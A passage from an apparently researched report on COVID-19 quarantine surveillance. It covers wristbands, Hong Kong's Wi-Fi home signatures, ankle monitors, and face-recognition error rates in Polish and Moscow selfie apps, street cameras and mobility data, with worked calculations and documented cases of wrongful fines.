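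Staff had to answer every alert the tracking software raised, and eventually there were too many people to track. In February 2022, with 38,691 new cases in a day and nearly 150,000 people under treatment at home, South Korea's government stopped GPS monitoring and moved the monitoring staff to help with home treatment, according to Kim (2022), in *Omicron forces S. Korea to end GPS monitoring, some checkups*.

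### Wristbands that tie a person to a phone

A quarantine wristband usually contains a small Bluetooth transmitter, and the wearer's phone measures the strength of its signal. If the signal fades or the strap breaks, the system reports that the wearer and the phone have been separated. The band does not need to determine its own location because the system uses the phone's position as the wearer's, including any error in it.

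South Korea reserved its electronic wristband, the Safe Band, for people who had already broken quarantine or ignored calls checking on them. Cho reported that the government announced the band on 11 April 2020 and introduced it on 27 April, with 1,970 distributed around the country. According to Cho's *Self-quarantine violators face imprisonment and fines even if wearing an Ansim Band*, officials admitted that they had too little legal basis to force anyone to wear it, so they asked violators to sign a consent form. Those who refused had to finish their quarantine in a government facility at their own expense, which cost about 100,000 won a day.

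The first two wearers put the bands on in early May. One had gone to a coffee shop in Daegu and the other for a walk near a school in Busan. Choi and Jo report in *Stopped by a cafe, took a walk* that officials learned of the first outing from an acquaintance and the second from a local resident. The person in Daegu refused the band at first but accepted it the next day, when officials arrived to enforce the move to a facility. According to officials, the app detected neither outing, though two cases are too few to show how often it missed people.

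Bahrain gave bracelets to everyone in home isolation, whether or not they had broken a rule. The first official account, the Information & eGovernment Authority's *IGA Officially launches 'BeAware Bahrain' application* (2020), dated 31 March, describes a GPS bracelet that alerted health workers when the wearer went 15 metres beyond a pre-set area. Four days later, the Ministry of Health's *iGA begins distribution of electronic bracelets compatible with 'BeAware' app* (2020) gave the limit as 15 metres from the phone. The later version is technically much more credible. A 15-metre satellite fence would produce about 47 false exits a day even if position errors had a spread of only 10 metres, whereas a Bluetooth link can detect a 15-metre separation, although walls weaken the signal and make the distance uncertain.

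Users in Bahrain set their own home location in the app when they arrived and could phone a hotline to correct it. This avoids the risk of a clerk mistyping the address, but if the phone's location reading is wrong at that moment, the geofence is set in the wrong place. Officials could also ask at random for a photograph showing the wearer's face and the bracelet together, which would reveal whether someone had taken it off or put it on a relative. Breaking the rules could bring at least three months in prison, a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 dinars, or both.

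### Hong Kong's home signature

Hong Kong avoided satellite positioning. The city's towers weaken or block the signal, and many residential buildings connect directly to a shopping mall, so a person could take the lift down and go shopping without their phone receiving a satellite signal. In March 2020 the government adopted StayHomeSafe, an app from Compathnion, a company led by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). HKUST's *In Focus* (2020) describes the app's method, which the team named Signature Home.

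On arrival, the user walks around the flat while the app samples the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile signals in each part. The combination of signals and their strengths forms a signature of the home. In one flat this might be a strong signal from the household's router, faint ones from two neighbours' routers and a moderate one from a base station. In the mall downstairs, these signals weaken and the app picks up shops' routers instead. When the readings differ enough from the signature, the app infers that the person has probably left.

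The signature can change even when the person stays still, for example when a neighbour replaces a router or a power cut shuts off the signals from half the building. The developers used machine learning to let the signature adapt to such changes, but an app that adapts too slowly raises false alarms, and one that adapts too readily could learn a new place as home. *Wireless Technologies for Social Distancing in the Time of COVID-19* notes that contact-tracing apps relying on Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal strength often fail in crowds or among obstructions. A dense block of flats presents the same difficulty for quarantine apps.

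The first wristbands carried only a printed QR code, which the wearer had to scan from time to time. By 20 March only a third of the first 6,000 were active, and users complained of faults. Because the code did nothing between scans, people could leave the phone at home and hope not to receive a request to scan. The following week, after issuing more than 32,000 printed bands, the government began giving Bluetooth bands to arrivals from Europe and the United States, Low reported in *Coronavirus*.

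The government and the developers both said the method protected privacy because it established only whether a person was inside or outside the home. The claim has some merit, since a person who left would set off an alert but the system would have no map of where they went. But the protection depends on what the app transmits. A list of nearby routers reveals a location to anyone who has a database of routers, and HKUST wrote only that the system *could* be built to inform the authorities of exits alone. In August 2022 the manager of the home quarantine team said in *Using tech to combat epidemic* (2022) that the monitoring system received signals from the wristbands and the app continuously, in real time. Singh and colleagues list GPS among the signals the system used, which contradicts the government's account and may come from the news reports their review relied on.

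By that time the city was also using the bands for isolation. From 15 July 2022, everyone who tested positive and stayed at home had to wear one. An alert led to a phone call from a support centre, and staff passed cases of damaged bands to the Department of Health. Cutting the band off or deleting the app was a crime, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a fine of 10,000 Hong Kong dollars. At the busiest times, more than 700 civil servants and volunteers ran the system from four monitoring centres.

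### Ankle monitors ordered by US judges

A GPS ankle monitor, which US courts ordinarily use for people on bail or parole, has its own satellite receiver and mobile connection. The wearer cannot leave it at home, but walls interfere with its satellite positioning, as they do with a phone's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the devices are uncomfortable, can trigger false alarms and often have to be paid for by the wearer.

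Judges in Louisville, Kentucky, began ordering ankle monitors in March 2020, and JURIST's *Kentucky judges order ankle monitors for patients breaking COVID-19 quarantine* (2020) counted at least four orders. The earliest followed a shopping trip on 21 March. On 27 March Judge Charles Cunningham confined two people who shared a house. One had tested positive on 23 March, and health officials had found that person out walking three days later. The other had not tested positive but was refusing to stay in, the local broadcaster WDRB reported. The following week Judge Angela Bisig issued an order against a resident identified in court papers only as D.L., who lived with one confirmed patient and one presumed patient. A relative said that D.L. often left the house, and the health department had tried for days to get a reply.

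JURIST calls all of them patients, but at least two were in quarantine, not isolation. The court had evidence that they had been exposed and were going out, but none that they were infected. However, each order was based on a particular person's conduct. A sheriff's deputy delivered each order, and a corrections officer then went to the home and fitted the device, according to The Washington Times (2020).

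On 6 April 2020 Chief Judge Charles King of Kanawha County, West Virginia, authorised the sheriff and the health department in advance to put a monitor on people under quarantine orders if both agencies agreed. The City of Charleston's *Kanawha County Circuit Court Chief Judge enters an order* (2020) described this as a last resort for people who had tested positive and refused to stay at home. The text quoted in the law firm Jackson Kelly's *Kanawha Judge Issues Order for Ankle Monitors for Violators of COVID-19 Quarantine* (2020) is broader. It covers anyone "infected or likely infected" whose movement the officials find it necessary to restrict, and the passage granting the power does not require an earlier breach.

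The judge's reasons were practical. State law already let a county board of health confine people to their homes and post guards, and the health department had asked the sheriff to supply them. The judge found that using deputies as guards would be expensive and could leave too few for other police work.

Hawaii considered making everyone who arrived from outside the state wear an ankle monitor during the fourteen-day quarantine. According to EFF, the state reportedly shelved the plan after its attorney general raised concerns.

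## Face recognition at home and in the street

A phone's location does not show who is carrying it. Hong Kong and Bahrain addressed this by attaching transmitters to quarantined people's wrists, while Taiwan phoned and visited them. Poland, Moscow and South Australia told people to take selfies, which requires only a phone with a front camera. Moscow also searched its street camera images for people who should have been at home.

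A selfie check can use face verification, while a camera search needs face identification. The same software can do both, but identification is much harder, and its errors affect different people.

### From a face to a vector

The software finds the face in the picture and passes it to a neural network, a program that turns the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template or vector. Developers tune the network on very large numbers of example photos until two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number measures a simple feature such as the width of the nose. Grother, Ngan and Watson write in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that templates follow no common standard and that companies treat their networks as trade secrets.

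A second, much simpler program compares two templates and produces a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If both vectors have length one, this is the sum of the products of their matching numbers:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Identical vectors score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Suppose Ruta, the traveller in home quarantine, has to send selfies, and a toy network produces only two numbers for each face. Her reference photo, taken on the first day, gives the vector (0.8, 0.6).

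| New photo | Vector | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ruta beside a window | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Ruta in a dim hallway | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Ruta's sister | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| A stranger | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The system accepts a photo if its score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would reject Ruta's photo from the dim hallway, which is a false rejection. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept her sister's photo, which is a false match, and Ruta could go out and leave her sister to answer the requests. A threshold of 0.7 sorts these four photos correctly, but real systems have no perfect threshold, because over millions of photos the scores of bad pictures of one person overlap with the scores of close lookalikes. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite.

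A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the person is Ruta. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns against reading scores as probabilities and notes that some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use one from 300 to 10,000. The owner of the system chooses the threshold, so the balance between accepting impostors and rejecting the right person is a policy decision. For quarantine, a lenient threshold seems better, because an impostor has to resemble the person and be willing to sit at home with that person's phone, whereas a strict threshold sends police to people who are at home and possibly ill.

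Storing templates instead of photos gives less protection than it might seem to. According to *Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), notes from a meeting where Patrick Grother of NIST spoke, it is possible to work back from a template's numbers to a face.

### One photo or a whole list

In verification the software makes one comparison. In identification it compares the new face with all N people on a list, and for a passer-by who is not on the list, every entry is another chance of a false match. If each comparison goes wrong with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

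P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in a million, a selfie check would wrongly accept one impostor attempt in a million. At the same threshold, a search against a list of 10,000 people would wrongly flag 1 per cent of passers-by, and a search against a list of a million would wrongly flag 63 per cent. The formula is approximate, because some faces have many lookalikes, but it explains why the operator of a large search has to set a stricter threshold and so misses more of the people it is looking for.

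Relatives make face searches even harder. Mei Ngan, one of the NIST researchers, had a photo in a test collection of 12 million mugshots. When the team searched the collection with a picture of Ngan's sister, ten algorithms put Ngan at the top of the results, with a weak score. A score threshold could have removed that match, but without one, a police officer looking for the sister would have seen Ngan's face first.

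Investigators using face identification often judge a ranked list of the most similar faces by eye, which requires no similarity threshold. A system that raises alerts automatically needs one, and NIST's published error rates depend on which of these uses it was testing.

### How often the algorithms err

Most published accuracy figures come from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photos that the developers cannot see. For verification, the usual measure is the false rejection rate at a strict threshold, often one that wrongly accepts only one in a million comparisons between different people.

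In August 2020 the best algorithms wrongly rejected between 0.25 and 0.35 per cent of genuine pairs of visa photos or mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The mugshot threshold was looser, at one false match in 100,000. Grother and colleagues show that algorithms from Rank One Computing, a firm in Denver, wrongly rejected 28 per cent of genuine pairs in 2017 and less than 0.2 per cent in 2023. They also ran old and new algorithms on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2021 and one from 2022 matched them strongly.

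More recently, the gains have depended on the kind of photo. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, compared the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The error rate on mugshots had hardly changed. Errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 when the software compared visa photos with border photos, and by a factor of more than three when the head was turned more than 45 degrees. Klare, who works for the Denver company, suspected that many of the remaining mugshot errors come from twins, poor images or wrong labels in the test itself.

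A government that buys an average face recognition product should not expect it to match the leaders' results. By March 2026 NIST's verification test included more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on border photos, with a false rejection rate of 1.08 per cent when the false match rate was one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Border photos are harder to match than visa photos, so comparing that rate with the 2020 figures overstates the difference between the algorithms.

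Identification has improved just as much. NIST reported in 2018 that 0.2 per cent of searches failed to return the right person, down from 4 per cent in 2014. In March 2025 the eleventh-ranked algorithm put the right person first in 99.93 per cent of searches that compared low-quality webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. This measure, intended for investigators, counts only searches for people who are in the collection, so it does not measure false alarms. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of searches, Rank One's algorithms missed 31 per cent of people in a collection of the same size in 2018 and under 0.3 per cent in 2023. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that most of the leading algorithms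 in early 2026 were those of the previous year.

Photos from police stations, visa offices and border posts differ from selfies that people take while ill in bed. Klare pointed out that no ongoing public test measures how well software matches selfies to identity documents, although banks do this on a large scale. A quarantine app has an advantage over a bank because its reference photo is only a few days old, so ageing causes no errors. But people take that photo at home, possibly in poor light with an old phone, and a bad reference photo spoils every later comparison.

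Masks are mainly a problem for street cameras, because people at home can take them off for a selfie. A mask hides the nose and mouth, which leaves the network less of the face to analyse. NIST tests masked faces separately, and developers had entered 319 algorithms by March 2023, according to *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a commentary on the results by the company Neurotechnology. The low error rates for ordinary photos therefore do not apply to a street search in 2020, when many passers-by wore masks.

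### Errors that differ between groups

False rejections and false matches both vary between groups, but by very different amounts. For one competitive American algorithm, Grother and colleagues show false rejection rates between 0.16 and 0.54 per cent depending on the country of birth. They attribute much of the problem to photography. Dark skin reflects less light, which increases the contrast between bright highlights and the rest of the face, and many cameras cannot record the whole range. The face is then underexposed and lacks details that the network needs. Better cameras and lighting can reduce this, but an app cannot control the lighting in someone's home.

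The gaps in false matches are much larger. In NIST's test of searches, one algorithm produced false alarms about 200 times as often for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe, and about 19 times as often for women born in West Africa. Part of the first gap arises because the collection held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, which gave more chances of a lookalike. If false matches occur mostly within a person's own group, adjusting for this 3.4-fold difference lowers the ratio from 200 to about 60. The collection held only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. These estimates are rough because people had differing numbers of photos in the collection, and NIST warns that its ratios do not carry over to other collections.

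Other tests have found smaller ratios. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that false match rates in seven open systems differed by a factor of 2.8 to 3.6 between the groups with the highest and lowest rates on photos, and by 3.2 to 3.9 on images of security-camera quality. For another system, tested on real faces, the factor was 8.7, and the false match rate for women was 2.5 times that for men. The gap therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and the photos. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that NIST still found demographic disparities in its September 2026 verification update.

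A selfie check can harm a person who is obeying quarantine by wrongly rejecting their photo, but the gaps between demographic groups in this error are small in absolute terms. A false match in a selfie check only helps someone who had another person take the selfie for them. In a street search, a false match sends the police to the wrong person. Because the widest disparities are in false matches, they are a stronger argument against street cameras than against selfie checks.

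### Poland's Home Quarantine app

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs launched the Home Quarantine app on 19 March 2020 and made it compulsory from 1 April. Users registered a phone number and uploaded a reference selfie. They could then receive a message at any hour requiring a new selfie within 20 minutes. The system compared the new face with the reference photo, and the phone's GPS position with the address in a national database of people in quarantine. If either did not match, or the time ran out, the system automatically alerted the police, who were to visit the address.

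The ministry published nothing about how the face comparison worked, so nobody outside the project could check its threshold or error rate. According to Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, independent experts who examined the app thought it most probably used a ready-made component from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The app was meant to replace police visits. AlgorithmWatch's *Inside Poland's stay-at-home "selfie" app* describes how Sławomir Gadek, who went into quarantine in April 2020, answered three requests a day for a week with a selfie and his location. Two police officers still came once a day, phoned from a different number each time and asked him to wave from the balcony. Gadek said the visits may have been due to the confusion of the first weeks, but officers kept visiting people in quarantine long after that.

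Other users received too few requests or none. One reviewer wrote that the app stopped sending tasks after a couple of days, and that the police then kept bothering him for not doing them. AlgorithmWatch's reporter had to quarantine in April 2021, a year after the app became compulsory, and in ten days received no request, phone call or visit. Missing requests could therefore bring the police to the home of someone who was complying, or leave a person in quarantine unchecked.

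By late 2021 the app had more than 20,000 reviews in the two app stores, and the overwhelming majority were negative. People with a grievance are more likely to write reviews, so the reviews do not show how often the app failed. Poland's data protection office had received only two complaints about malfunctions, but people who get no prompts from the app have little reason to complain to that office. One of the two complainants had received reminders to install the app without being in quarantine, which was an error in the quarantine list rather than in face recognition or satellite positioning.

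Users also shared ways to cheat. Some changed their phones' location settings to send the app a false position. A user could then take a genuine selfie in a park and pass both checks, because the face was right and the reported position was home. Others posted joke pictures of themselves outdoors holding up cardboard cut-outs of their rooms. The cardboard would matter only if an official looked at the photo, because software that compares faces ignores the background.

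A more technical trick bypasses the camera by using a program to feed a stored image into the app as if the camera had just taken it. Klare considers this kind of attack the biggest threat to selfie checks in general. The image can be a real photo of the right person, so even a perfect face comparison would accept it. To stop the attack, the app must verify that the picture is live and comes from the phone's own camera.

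### Three selfies a day for two weeks

A small error rate grows when people have to pass the same check over and over. Suppose that the software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine selfies, which is close to the rate of Iris ID's algorithm on border photos. Three requests a day for 14 days make 42 checks. The chance of passing all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 42 times, or about 0.66, so the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is

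1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 34%

Among 1,000 people who never left home, about 340 would have at least one rejection, and the system would record about 420 rejections in all. The result depends strongly on the error rate:

| False rejections per selfie | At least one in 42 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | 6.5% |
| 0.54% | 20% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 5% | 88% |

The first two rows use the lowest and highest rates by country of birth from NIST's slides. The gap between them is less than half a percentage point per photo but grows to more than 13 points over a quarantine.

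The calculation assumes that each selfie passes or fails independently of the others, but in practice failures cluster. If one person in a hundred had a useless reference photo and everyone else always passed, the average failure rate would still be 1 per cent, but only ten people in 1,000 would have any trouble, and each of them would fail 42 times. The 20-minute limit leaves time for several more attempts, which helps someone who moved the phone too quickly but does little for someone whose reference photo is bad.

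The harm from a rejected selfie depends on how the authorities respond. In Poland, the police visited, which was unpleasant but gave the person a chance to show that they were at home. Moscow's system issued a fine directly after a missed selfie.

### Moscow's automatic fines

Moscow reintroduced its Social Monitoring app in April 2020, after withdrawing a first version within days. It covered people with COVID-19 and anyone with symptoms of a respiratory infection, and people who lived with them also had to stay at home. Patients signed a form whose small print required them to install the app. It tracked the phone's location and, at random times, requested an immediate selfie to show that the user had not gone out without the phone. Anyone who missed a request was automatically fined 4,000 roubles, then about 56 US dollars, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Leaving home or failing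 to install the app also led to fines.

In little more than a month, the authorities issued some 54,000 fines, worth about three million dollars, among nearly 70,000 registered users, according to Associated Press' *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines*. Human Rights Watch had counted 53,000 fines by 20 May and reported that 30 per cent of those fined had received more than one. At most about 41,000 people were therefore fined, which is still a large proportion of those monitored.

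Many complaints were about the timing of the photo requests. Some arrived in the middle of the night, and users woke to find they had already been fined. One patient fell asleep in the ambulance on the way to hospital and was fined for not answering. Others tried to comply, but the picture froze or the phone failed to send it. Maria Alexeyeva, a nurse who had caught the virus at work, struggled for days with an app that crashed whenever she tried to take the photo. She ended her isolation with 11 fines totalling 620 dollars, more than her monthly wage.

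Errors in face comparison or satellite positioning cannot explain some of the fines. Euronews reported that Grigory Sakharov received two for days when he was still in hospital, before he had installed the app. The journalist Alexander Murashev received one for a period before the app's release. Svetlana Bystrova never installed it and received four fines, two of them because the app had supposedly located her outside her flat. These cases suggest that the records contained wrong dates or listed one person's data under another person's name.

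The authorities insisted that the fines were justified and had gone to people who repeatedly broke quarantine. The head of the city's Information Technology Department said that "no fines were issued by mistake". Alexei Nemeryuk, deputy chief of staff to the mayor, ruled out an amnesty and said that people could appeal. City Hall nevertheless announced that it was cancelling 468 fines for missed selfies because the requests had come at night. It also cancelled the two fines issued to Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had been bedridden for a year, and officials apologised to her.

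The 468 cancelled fines are less than 1 per cent of the total, but they include only the errors that the city chose to recognise. By the end of May people had filed more than 2,500 complaints and over 200 appeals. Leonid Solovyov of the legal aid group Apologia Protesta, who was helping more than 100 people, said that those fined had to prove they had done nothing wrong, while the authorities relied on the app's data alone. Someone who was asleep at home at three in the morning has little proof of it. The low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the other fines were correct.

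Human Rights Watch estimated that Moscow had wrongly fined hundreds of people, if not thousands. A more precise number isn't available because the city's system issued fines without a home visit. Its records therefore don't distinguish true alerts from false ones. In Poland, officers who visited after an alert could have recorded how many alerts concerned people who were at home.

The rules also made some compliant people leave home with the app running. It kept working until ten days after a clinic certified the end of the patient's sick leave, and patients had to go to the clinic for the certificate. Each trip risked another fine.

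In the documented cases from Poland and Moscow, people had problems with notifications, crashes, night-time requests and faulty lists. Nobody reported that the software mistook their face for somebody else's, but users may not be able to tell when this happens, because they learn only that a task has failed. Still, the evidence suggests that the reliability of the whole app mattered more than the accuracy of the face comparison, since a better algorithm would not have helped people who slept through a request.

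### South Australia's trial

South Australia began a trial of its own app in August 2021, and 171 people enrolled voluntarily. The app sent requests at random times, and users had 15 minutes to verify their face and location. Premier Steven Marshall called it the national pilot. Western Australia already used a similar app, which was compulsory for arrivals from high-risk areas such as Victoria. Users there had five minutes to respond before they risked a police visit.

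A shorter window leaves less time to hurry home. Suppose an app sends three requests a day at random times within 14 waking hours and checks location only as part of those requests, and a person who is out answers on returning home if there is still time. If the window is w minutes long, an outing of T minutes is detected only if a request arrives more than w minutes before the person returns. The chance of detection is 1 − (1 − (T − w)/840)³.

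| Time to answer | 30-minute errand | Two-hour outing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (Poland) | 3.5% | 32% |
| 15 minutes (South Australia) | 5.3% | 33% |
| 5 minutes (Western Australia) | 8.7% | 36% |

Giving people five minutes to respond instead of 20 more than doubles the chance of detecting a short errand but makes little difference for a long outing. It also flags people who miss a request because they are in the shower or asleep. Sending more requests would be more effective than shortening the window. Ten a day would detect a two-hour outing 72 per cent of the time under the 20-minute rule. But if the system wrongly rejected 1 per cent of valid responses, 76 per cent of people who obeyed the rules would have at least one wrongful rejection in a fortnight.

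The trial drew criticism from left-wing and right-wing commentators in the United States. In Australia, the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *I'd prefer an ankle tag* (2021) that face recognition software is often faulty and biased against women and people of colour. He had little hope that the South Australian government or GenVis, which developed Western Australia's app, had removed this bias if Google and Amazon had not. The Australian Human Rights Commission had called for a moratorium on face recognition in high-risk settings such as policing until it was better regulated.

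NIST's results support Walsh's claim that the disparities exist, but offer less support for their importance in this app. The extreme ratios concern false matches, and a resident of Adelaide confirming their own identity is at risk only from false rejections. The gap between false rejection rates of 0.16 and 0.54 per cent is still unfair if each failure can bring the police, and it could be wider with selfies taken in poor light. Grother and colleagues cite a similar dispute over Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier, whose discrimination claim concerned Microsoft software that compared drivers' selfies with their profile pictures. Uber answered that human reviewers checked the results.

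The South Australian trial was too small to show whether the system wrongly rejected some groups more often than others. If one participant in ten belonged to a group with the higher error rate, those 17 people would have completed 714 checks at three selfies a day for a fortnight. The higher rate would produce about four wrongful rejections and the lower one about one, a difference that chance could easily create or hide. Only a much larger test that reported results by group could have answered the objection.

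Walsh thought that an ankle tag would be simpler, more robust and harder to hack than a phone, whose location is easy to fake. He is probably right about deliberate cheating, but ankle tags are uncomfortable and give false alarms, so they are poor substitutes for an app that interrupts someone three times a day. He also objected that a quarantine app could make face recognition seem normal and make it easier to use on shoplifters or welfare claimants. Making face recognition more accurate does not address that objection and might strengthen it.

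### Searching Moscow's street cameras

People ordered to stay home in Moscow could switch off a phone or leave it behind, but they could not avoid the street cameras so easily. The city's Information Technology Department runs the face recognition system connected to the cameras. When a face matches an image on a police "wanted list", the system sends the match to law enforcement to investigate further. Human Rights Watch (2020) described this process in a statement on plans to extend the technology to ten other cities. The department says its officials never learn the names of the people on the list.

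To find people who have broken quarantine, the police need a list with photos of everyone under quarantine orders. In a live search, the software makes a template of each face that a camera records and compares it with every template on the list. A score above the threshold produces an alert with the place and time. Officers can also search stored footage for the face of one person they already suspect, whereas the live search covers everyone who walks past.

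Very little public information exists on the system's accuracy. In October 2020, Human Rights Watch was still calling on the government to publish verifiable statistics on its performance. The best evidence comes from leaked data. Anna Kuznetsova, of the digital rights organisation Roskomsvoboda, found records of people's movements for sale on the dark web and obtained a month of her own, from 79 cameras. The records were correct in 71 per cent of cases.

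If 29 per cent of the sightings were of somebody else, an official who fined her on the basis of one sighting would have been wrong nearly three times in ten. Two sightings on one day would be better evidence, but a neighbour who looks like her might pass both cameras. The figure comes from one person, so it may not be typical. It also leaves out the times she passed a camera and was not recognised, which would show how many people could break quarantine unnoticed.

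Matching errors like these have done serious harm elsewhere. According to Walsh, at least three Black people in the United States had been wrongly jailed because of face recognition errors by 2021. NIST's guide to its leaderboard cites Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose cameras searched for people on a watchlist. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and barred the company from using such surveillance for five years. Crowds make false matches a bigger problem, because almost no one who passes a street camera is on the watchlist.

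The plans for the ten cities included cameras at the entrances of apartment buildings, which could avoid much of this. If three residents of a building were under orders, the software would need to compare each face at that door with only three templates. At a threshold that gives one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly flag about three passers-by in a million, compared with one in a hundred for a citywide list of 10,000. The remaining errors would mainly affect relatives who live in the same building.

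Even a correct match shows only that someone was outside. Patients in Moscow had to go to a clinic for the certificate that ended their isolation, and a camera along the route would have recorded that trip just as it would a trip to a café.

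## Measuring whether a whole population stays home

A government that locks down a whole country can learn how many people are going out without learning who they are. Phone companies and app makers have location data from millions of phones, and in 2020 many of them used it to produce aggregate mobility data. Human Rights Watch reported that eight telecom companies had agreed to share such data with the European Commission. Ecuador announced a tool, SOS Covid, to monitor whether people were observing quarantine and to find crowded areas. Researchers and police also used cameras to watch for crowds.

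### From positions to a percentage

The measurement starts with a list of times and positions for each phone. A mobile operator gets these from its base stations. TELUS, a Canadian operator, treats a phone as moving when it switches to another station's area and as having arrived when it stays with one station for more than 30 seconds, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023). Data brokers instead buy GPS positions from weather, navigation and social media apps whose users have allowed location access.

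A program then guesses where each phone's owner lives. SafeGraph, an American data company with records from about 47 million devices, picks the small census area where the phone spends most of its nights. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* that this goes wrong for people who work at night. The program would record a night nurse's home as the hospital and treat a day spent asleep in bed as time away from home. Once the program has assigned a home, it can work out how long the phone stayed there, how far it travelled and what kinds of places it visited.

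*Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google calculated the figures in the reports, which first appeared on 2 April 2020. Google used data only from people who had turned on Location History, a setting that is off by default. For each day and each country, state or county, a program counted how many people had visited parks, grocery shops, transit stations and other kinds of places. It also counted those who had spent more than an hour at work, and averaged the hours people spent at home. The program added random noise to every figure and discarded any based on fewer than 100 people. It then compared each result with the median for the same weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020.

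If 5,000 tracked people in a county visited grocery shops on a normal Friday and 3,000 did so on a Friday in lockdown, Google would report a fall of 40 per cent. The noise on a county's count has a standard deviation of about six people, which makes almost no difference here but matters in sparsely populated places. Google withheld any percentage that had at least a 5 per cent chance of being wrong by more than ten points. If the baseline is about as noisy as a single day's count, Google would publish a 40 per cent fall only where about 290 or more tracked people normally made such a visit each day. Below that number, the report would show an asterisk.

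### What a 40 per cent fall can show

Figures like these are good at showing when movement changed and by roughly how much, but they cannot show who went out. A 40 per cent fall in visitors could mean that 40 per cent of people stopped going to the shops, or that everyone went on fewer days. Google counted each person at most once a day in each category, so somebody who cut three shopping trips a day to one would not change the figure.

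Population movement figures do not show whether a trip was allowed. Suppose everyone in two districts obeys the rules, but 60 per cent of workers in the first are nurses, drivers and shop assistants who still have to go to work, compared with 20 per cent in the second. Visits to workplaces would fall by 40 per cent in the first district and 80 per cent in the second. An official who used the fall to measure obedience would send police to the first district, probably the poorer one, although nobody there had broken a rule.

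The baseline can also mislead because it covers January and early February, which are winter in the northern hemisphere. Visits to parks there could rise above the baseline in May even if many people were staying at home.

### Whose phones the data include

Aggregate mobility data leave out people without a suitable phone, who are disproportionately old. Coston and colleagues cite estimates that 96 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone in 2019, compared with 53 per cent of those over 65. Older smartphone owners may also use fewer apps that share their location.

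The researchers tested SafeGraph's data for this bias at polling places, where they could learn the true number of visitors and their ages and races, because American voter files record who voted, where and how. For the 2018 general election in North Carolina, they matched 558 polling places and about 540,000 voters to SafeGraph's counts. They estimated each building's usual traffic from the days before and after, subtracted it from the election-day count, and divided the difference by the number of voters. The result is the building's *coverage*, the share of real visitors that the phone data recorded.

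SafeGraph's counts jumped on election day, so the data detected a real crowd, but the counts were very imprecise for single buildings. Polling places with 20 extra phones had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters. Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). To rule out some lasting feature of the buildings as the cause, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, and none gave a correlation as strongly negative.

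These correlations are weak, but they could have large practical effects. If a government had distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts, polling places whose voters were older and more often non-white would have received 37 per cent less than their share, and those with younger and whiter voters 33 per cent more. The test covers one state on one day in 2018, and the researchers stress that it concerns places rather than individuals.

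A percentage change partly avoids the problem, because a building whose coverage is always 5 per cent still shows the right fall. But it is inaccurate when groups with different coverage change their behaviour by different amounts. For example, a district might have equal numbers of younger and older residents who normally go out equally often. If younger people go out 60 per cent less in lockdown and older people 20 per cent less, the true fall is 40 per cent. If younger people are also twice as likely to carry a tracked phone, the data will show a fall of 47 per cent.

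Who the bias harms depends on how officials use the data. Coston and colleagues report that the California governor's office and cities including Los Angeles and San Francisco used SafeGraph data for COVID-19 policy, including the enforcement of social distancing. Because phones are missing from the counts in older and non-white neighbourhoods, those areas get fewer testing sites when a city uses the counts to place them, and would get fewer visits if it used the counts to send out inspectors.

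### How names return to location records

Before anyone combines the data into population counts, a company holds a separate record of each phone's movements, usually with a code in place of the name or number. The code protects people much less than it appears to. A colleague may know four places and times from someone's past month, such as a meeting, a dental appointment, a train journey and a birthday dinner. If only one record matches all four, a colleague with access to the file can see everywhere else that phone went, including any outing during a curfew.

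de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million people, with positions by the hour and accurate only to the nearest antenna. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Blurring the data helped little, because uniqueness fell only as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that rule, data ten times coarser would make people only about a fifth less unique.

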